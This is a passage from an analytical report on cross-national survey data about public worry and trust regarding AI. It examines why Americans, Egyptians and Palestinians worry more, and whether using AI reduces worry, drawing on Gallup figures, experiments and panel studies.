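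People in emerging economies may also feel better prepared. In a Melbourne Business School survey, they reported more AI training and literacy than people in advanced economies. But the survey relied on online panels, which may exaggerate the difference.

Gallup's results cast serious doubt on this explanation. Malawi and Bangladesh are among the poorest countries in the survey, but people there were even less likely than Americans to expect AI to help their country. Singapore is very rich, and people there are very positive about AI. Hope of economic gain may explain opinion in Nigeria or Vietnam, but it doesn't vary with national income in any simple way.

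High hopes also explain positive feelings about AI more directly than they explain low levels of worry. In six of the seven most worried countries, positive feelings are already more common than negative ones, so the open question is why so many people there are worried as well. Hope could help answer it only if it also reduces worry, for example because people who expect to gain from AI pay less attention to the risks.

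Few researchers have tested these explanations against one another across countries. The analysis by Bautista and colleagues is a start, but their statistical models only divide the variation in attitudes into differences between countries and differences within them. The models don't include income, trust in government or exposure to news, so they can't show which of these matters. Researchers could add such factors to an analysis of the same data, but 29 countries are too few to separate the effects of many factors that tend to occur together. Gallup's full survey of more than 140 countries would be much better.

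### Egypt and Palestine

Negative feelings were also more common than positive ones in Egypt and Palestine, but these two have little in common with the United States, and the pattern of feelings there also seems different. Worry was so common in the United States that positive feelings would not have led even at the international median of 72%. Egypt and Palestine are not among the seven most worried countries, so no more than about 57% of their AI-aware adults can have been worried. Negative feelings could outnumber positive ones there only if positive feelings were unusually rare or many people had negative feelings other than worry, such as sadness.

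Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that the results may partly reflect people's general emotional state. He argued that where worry and stress are already high, they may affect how people react to AI. He added that Gallup's data can't separate people's response to AI from their response to their wider circumstances.

War and displacement make this plausible for Palestine. But Gault mentions a more direct reason, which is that Israel has used AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. Palestinians who know this have grounds to fear AI itself, whatever their general mood. Gallup names everyday tools such as chatbots in its definition of AI, but Palestinians probably still thought of the military use when they answered.

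People in Egypt were also less likely than Americans to expect AI to help their country. They may have specific doubts about AI, or they may be gloomy about their country and expect little good from anything. Israel's result is a reason not to rely too heavily on general distress as an explanation, since Israel has also been at war but is one of Gallup's 34 positive countries. But the war has affected Israelis and Palestinians very differently, so the comparison doesn't rule distress out.

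Gault raises the possibility that Americans, too, were already anxious before anyone asked them about AI. Vigers (2026) provides some evidence of general unease in *Americans Lead World in Viewing Politics as Risk to Safety*, reporting that one in 10 Americans named politics as the greatest risk to their daily safety, a share that no other country exceeded. But most Americans did not give that answer, and general unease doesn't easily explain why concern about AI rose among young Americans while it fell among those aged 50 to 64.

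Gallup may be able to investigate this further than Diego-Rosell's caution suggests. Its *State of the World's Emotional Health Report* already draws on more than 145,000 interviews in 144 countries and areas. If the 2026 World Poll asked the same people about their general stress and their feelings about AI, Gallup could compare Egyptians under a lot of stress with other Egyptians. If both groups felt the same about AI, personal distress would be a poor explanation. But this comparison would not detect the effect of a national mood that affects everyone.

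## Whether using AI makes people less worried

Antipov reports that within most countries, people who use AI more often tend to worry less. The pattern between countries is the opposite, with daily use averaging 29% in the seven most worried countries in Gallup's poll and 17% in the other 30.

### Why the pattern reverses within countries

Both patterns can be true if something other than use makes people in some countries more worried. Suppose 30% of adults in a rich Western country use AI daily, and 60% of them are worried, compared with 70% of everyone else. Overall, 67% of adults are then worried. In a second country, 15% use AI daily, and 30% of them are worried, compared with 40% of everyone else, so 38.5% are worried overall. In both countries, the share who are worried is 10 points lower among daily users than among other people, yet worry is far more common in the country with twice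 the share of daily users.

More AI use would do little to close the gap between these countries. If daily use in the second country doubled to 30%, and the new daily users became as calm as the existing ones, worry there would fall by only 1.5 points, to 37%.

Comparing people within a country is a better way to learn how using AI affects people than comparing countries, because they share a government, a labour market and much of their news. But they still differ in many ways besides how often they use AI.

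### Worry at each level of use

Antipov gives Gallup's figures for two of the worried countries.

| Use of AI | Worried, United States | Worried, Canada | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily | 68% | 54% | 14 |
| Less often | 80% | 72% | 8 |
| Never | 74% | 69% | 5 |
| All AI-aware adults | 74% | 64% | 10 |

Americans are more worried than Canadians at every level of use, so differences in use can't explain why worry is highest in the United States. If all AI-aware Americans worried only as much as daily users do, the American figure would be 68%, still a point above the Netherlands. That gap could be due to chance, but the calculation also assumes an extreme change among Americans and no change in Dutch use. If about 30% of AI-aware Americans use AI daily, a more realistic increase to 46%, the level in Singapore, would lower worry by only one or two points.

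Less frequent users of AI worry most in both the United States and Canada. If familiarity steadily reduced worry, people who had never used AI would worry most. The gap between these two groups is small, at six points in the United States and three in Canada, and either could be due to chance if each group contains about 300 people. The gaps between less frequent and daily users, 12 and 18 points, are probably too large for that. Daily users therefore do seem less worried, but there is no sign that less frequent users are less worried than people who have never used AI.

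Some occasional users may have found AI unpleasant or alarmingly capable and so never became daily users. Others may use it only because their employer requires it. Many people who have never used AI may rarely think about it, which would keep their worry down.

Antipov's middle group may also leave some people out. Gallup's trust figures separate weekly users from less frequent ones, but Antipov gives only one figure for worry between "daily" and "never". According to Begeek, 29% of Canadians use AI daily. Overall worry in Canada is 64%, so everyone else would have to average about 68%, but Antipov's Canadian figures for the middle group and for people who never use AI are both higher. Rounding could explain some of the discrepancy, but weekly users may be a separate group that worries less. If so, the familiarity explanation would fit somewhat better, because worry would start to fall with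 weekly use.

The daily group also includes both people who use AI once a day and people who use it many times a day, as Gallup found in its test interviews. Publishing the two groups' levels of worry separately would show whether worry keeps falling as use increases.

### Trust at each level of use

Trust in AI's accuracy is linked to use more consistently than worry is. Antipov reports that 45% of Americans who use AI daily strongly trust its accuracy, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of those who use it less often and 8% of those who have never used it.

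Daily users and people who have never used AI differ by 37 points in their trust in AI's answers, but by only 6 in their worry about AI. Whatever builds that trust evidently does little to reduce worry. That makes sense, because someone can learn from experience that a chatbot is usually right about tax rules or recipes without learning anything about whether AI will eliminate jobs. More accurate AI models might therefore earn more trust from Americans and still leave them almost as worried.

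### Does use change attitudes, or do attitudes change use?

Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that the "biggest unanswered question is causality". Experience with AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people who already trust AI may be more willing to use it. Gallup says its survey can't show which explanation is true, or whether both are. Gallup asked about use and attitudes in the same interview, so it has no record of how daily users felt before they started.

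The second explanation is especially plausible for trust, because a person who thinks AI is often wrong has little reason to consult it every day.

Google was less cautious about its own survey, claiming in a summary reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Google's study shows how public perceptions on AI have evolved* that familiarity with AI "continues to create optimism". The evidence is that 69% of users and 86% of frequent users were excited about AI, compared with 53% of the public. But the figures would look the same if people who were already excited about AI used it more, and using it didn't change how they felt.

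A third factor could also affect both how much people use AI and how much they worry about it. If some of the groups that Pew Research Center found most concerned, such as older people, also use AI less, daily users would be less worried than average even if using AI had no effect on worry.

Trust in institutions could work in a similar way. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times. People with consistently higher political trust, especially trust in the European Union, had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. If such people also take up AI sooner, part of the difference in attitudes between users and nonusers existed before the users started using it.

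### Experiments

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who uses AI. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran what is probably the largest such experiment on attitudes to chatbots, reported in *Rage Against the Machine?*. In July 2023, they gave 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered questions about AI.

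The people encouraged to use ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, both to people like them and in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses. Because people were assigned at random, this is good evidence that using a chatbot can improve attitudes toward AI.

The study is weaker evidence that the improvement lasts. The median participant finished the survey in 28 minutes, so the answers show how people felt just after using a helpful tool. If every session had a lasting effect of this size, American daily users should be far calmer than people who have never used AI, but Gallup found a difference of only six points. However, the two surveys asked different questions, and all the British participants already had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used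 them.

Using ChatGPT did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs to technology or to someone more skilled with it. But the ChatGPT group was more supportive of government retraining programmes. Haslberger and colleagues conclude that these people expected to benefit but were concerned about others.

More recent American surveys also suggest that using AI does little to reduce worry about jobs. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they used it at work. Axios' *AI users see brighter job futures, study says* (2025) reports that 55% of young Americans saw AI as a threat to their careers, regardless of whether they used it.

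The British result may also be out of date. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT was still new in mid-2023 and that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more.

Smaller experiments found less effect on general attitudes. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) studied 220 people in April 2023. A short conversation with a chatbot made people less afraid of that chatbot and of AI in familiar areas such as medicine. It didn't reduce their fear of more abstract or speculative uses, or make them more hopeful about what AI could do for society. This could explain how Americans can be at ease with a chatbot they use every day and still worry about AI.

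*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* (2026) tested longer use. Fifty-two people at a university in Singapore spent five days in 2025 chatting with ChatGPT as a friend, for at least five minutes a day, and another five days writing a journal. Their general attitudes to AI were no different after the two weeks. But about half chatted first, so any lasting effect would have carried over into their journaling week and been hard to detect. With 52 people, the experiment could also easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

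In an even longer experiment, people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days and said before and after whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI or a human. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that the conversations shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen AI support. But people can start confiding in a chatbot and still worry as much about AI's effects on their country.

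People also encounter AI when others use it to make decisions about them. In an experiment with more than 1,500 workers, Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned people to a human manager or an "AI boss". According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), having an AI boss had little effect on workers' views about using AI in government decisions, but factual information about AI changed those views significantly. If the same is true of worry, what people read and hear about AI could affect it more than whether they use AI. That would fit the idea that warnings about AI have made Americans more worried.

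### Following people over time

Studies that survey the same people repeatedly can show whether attitudes change after people start using AI, though they can't rule out other causes as well as an experiment can. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They reported becoming more dependent on AI, while both their positive and negative attitudes weakened. A similar change could lower both the worried share and the positive share on Gallup's yes/no items, so a drop in worry wouldn't necessarily mean that people had become more favourable to AI.

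*ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI* describes a survey conducted once before ChatGPT's release and once after. The population as a whole became more cautious about AI in healthcare, but among people who had been undecided, those who had tried ChatGPT were more likely to come to see benefits. People chose whether to try ChatGPT, so those who did may already have been more open to AI.

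Other studies show how hard it is to isolate the effect of using AI. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) compared the views of employees at a state transportation department before and after an eight-week trial of Microsoft's Copilot. The employees also received training, and the first questionnaire asked about their expectations while the second asked about their experience. Either the training or the change in questions could have affected their answers about trust. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* surveyed American AI users six times, but the number of participants fell from 1,007 to 434. If people who had lost interest in AI were more likely to drop out, the answers of those who stayed would overstate users' trust.

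### Rising use in the United States

The Next Web (2026) reports that 49% of Americans told Pew in February 2026 that they used chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. Yet the share who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023. Gallup's own figures suggest that this isn't strong evidence against the idea that using AI reduces worry.

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows how often Americans used AI for personal activities in April and November 2025. The table combines that data with Gallup's figures for worry to show how worry would have changed if people who moved to a different frequency of use had taken on the average worry of their new group.

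| Personal use of AI | April 2025 | November 2025 | Worried, according to Gallup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily | 14% | 21% | 68% |
| Less often | 35% | 42% | 80% |
| Never | 51% | 38% | 74% |
| Predicted overall worry | 75% | 75% | |

Overall worry would not have changed, because the growth in daily use would have lowered it by about as much as the growth in occasional use would have raised it. Even if weekly users worried as little as daily users, the predicted fall would be only about half a point. NORC's question covers only personal use, so its groups match Gallup's only roughly. Still, stable concern is about what one would expect even if daily use makes people calmer.

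The share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. In Gallup's American figures, worry is only six points lower among daily users than among people who never use AI, so even a large increase in use could not have offset that rise. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) similarly found that trust in the AI industry has declined since October 2025 while use has kept rising, even though most consumers trust themselves to use AI.
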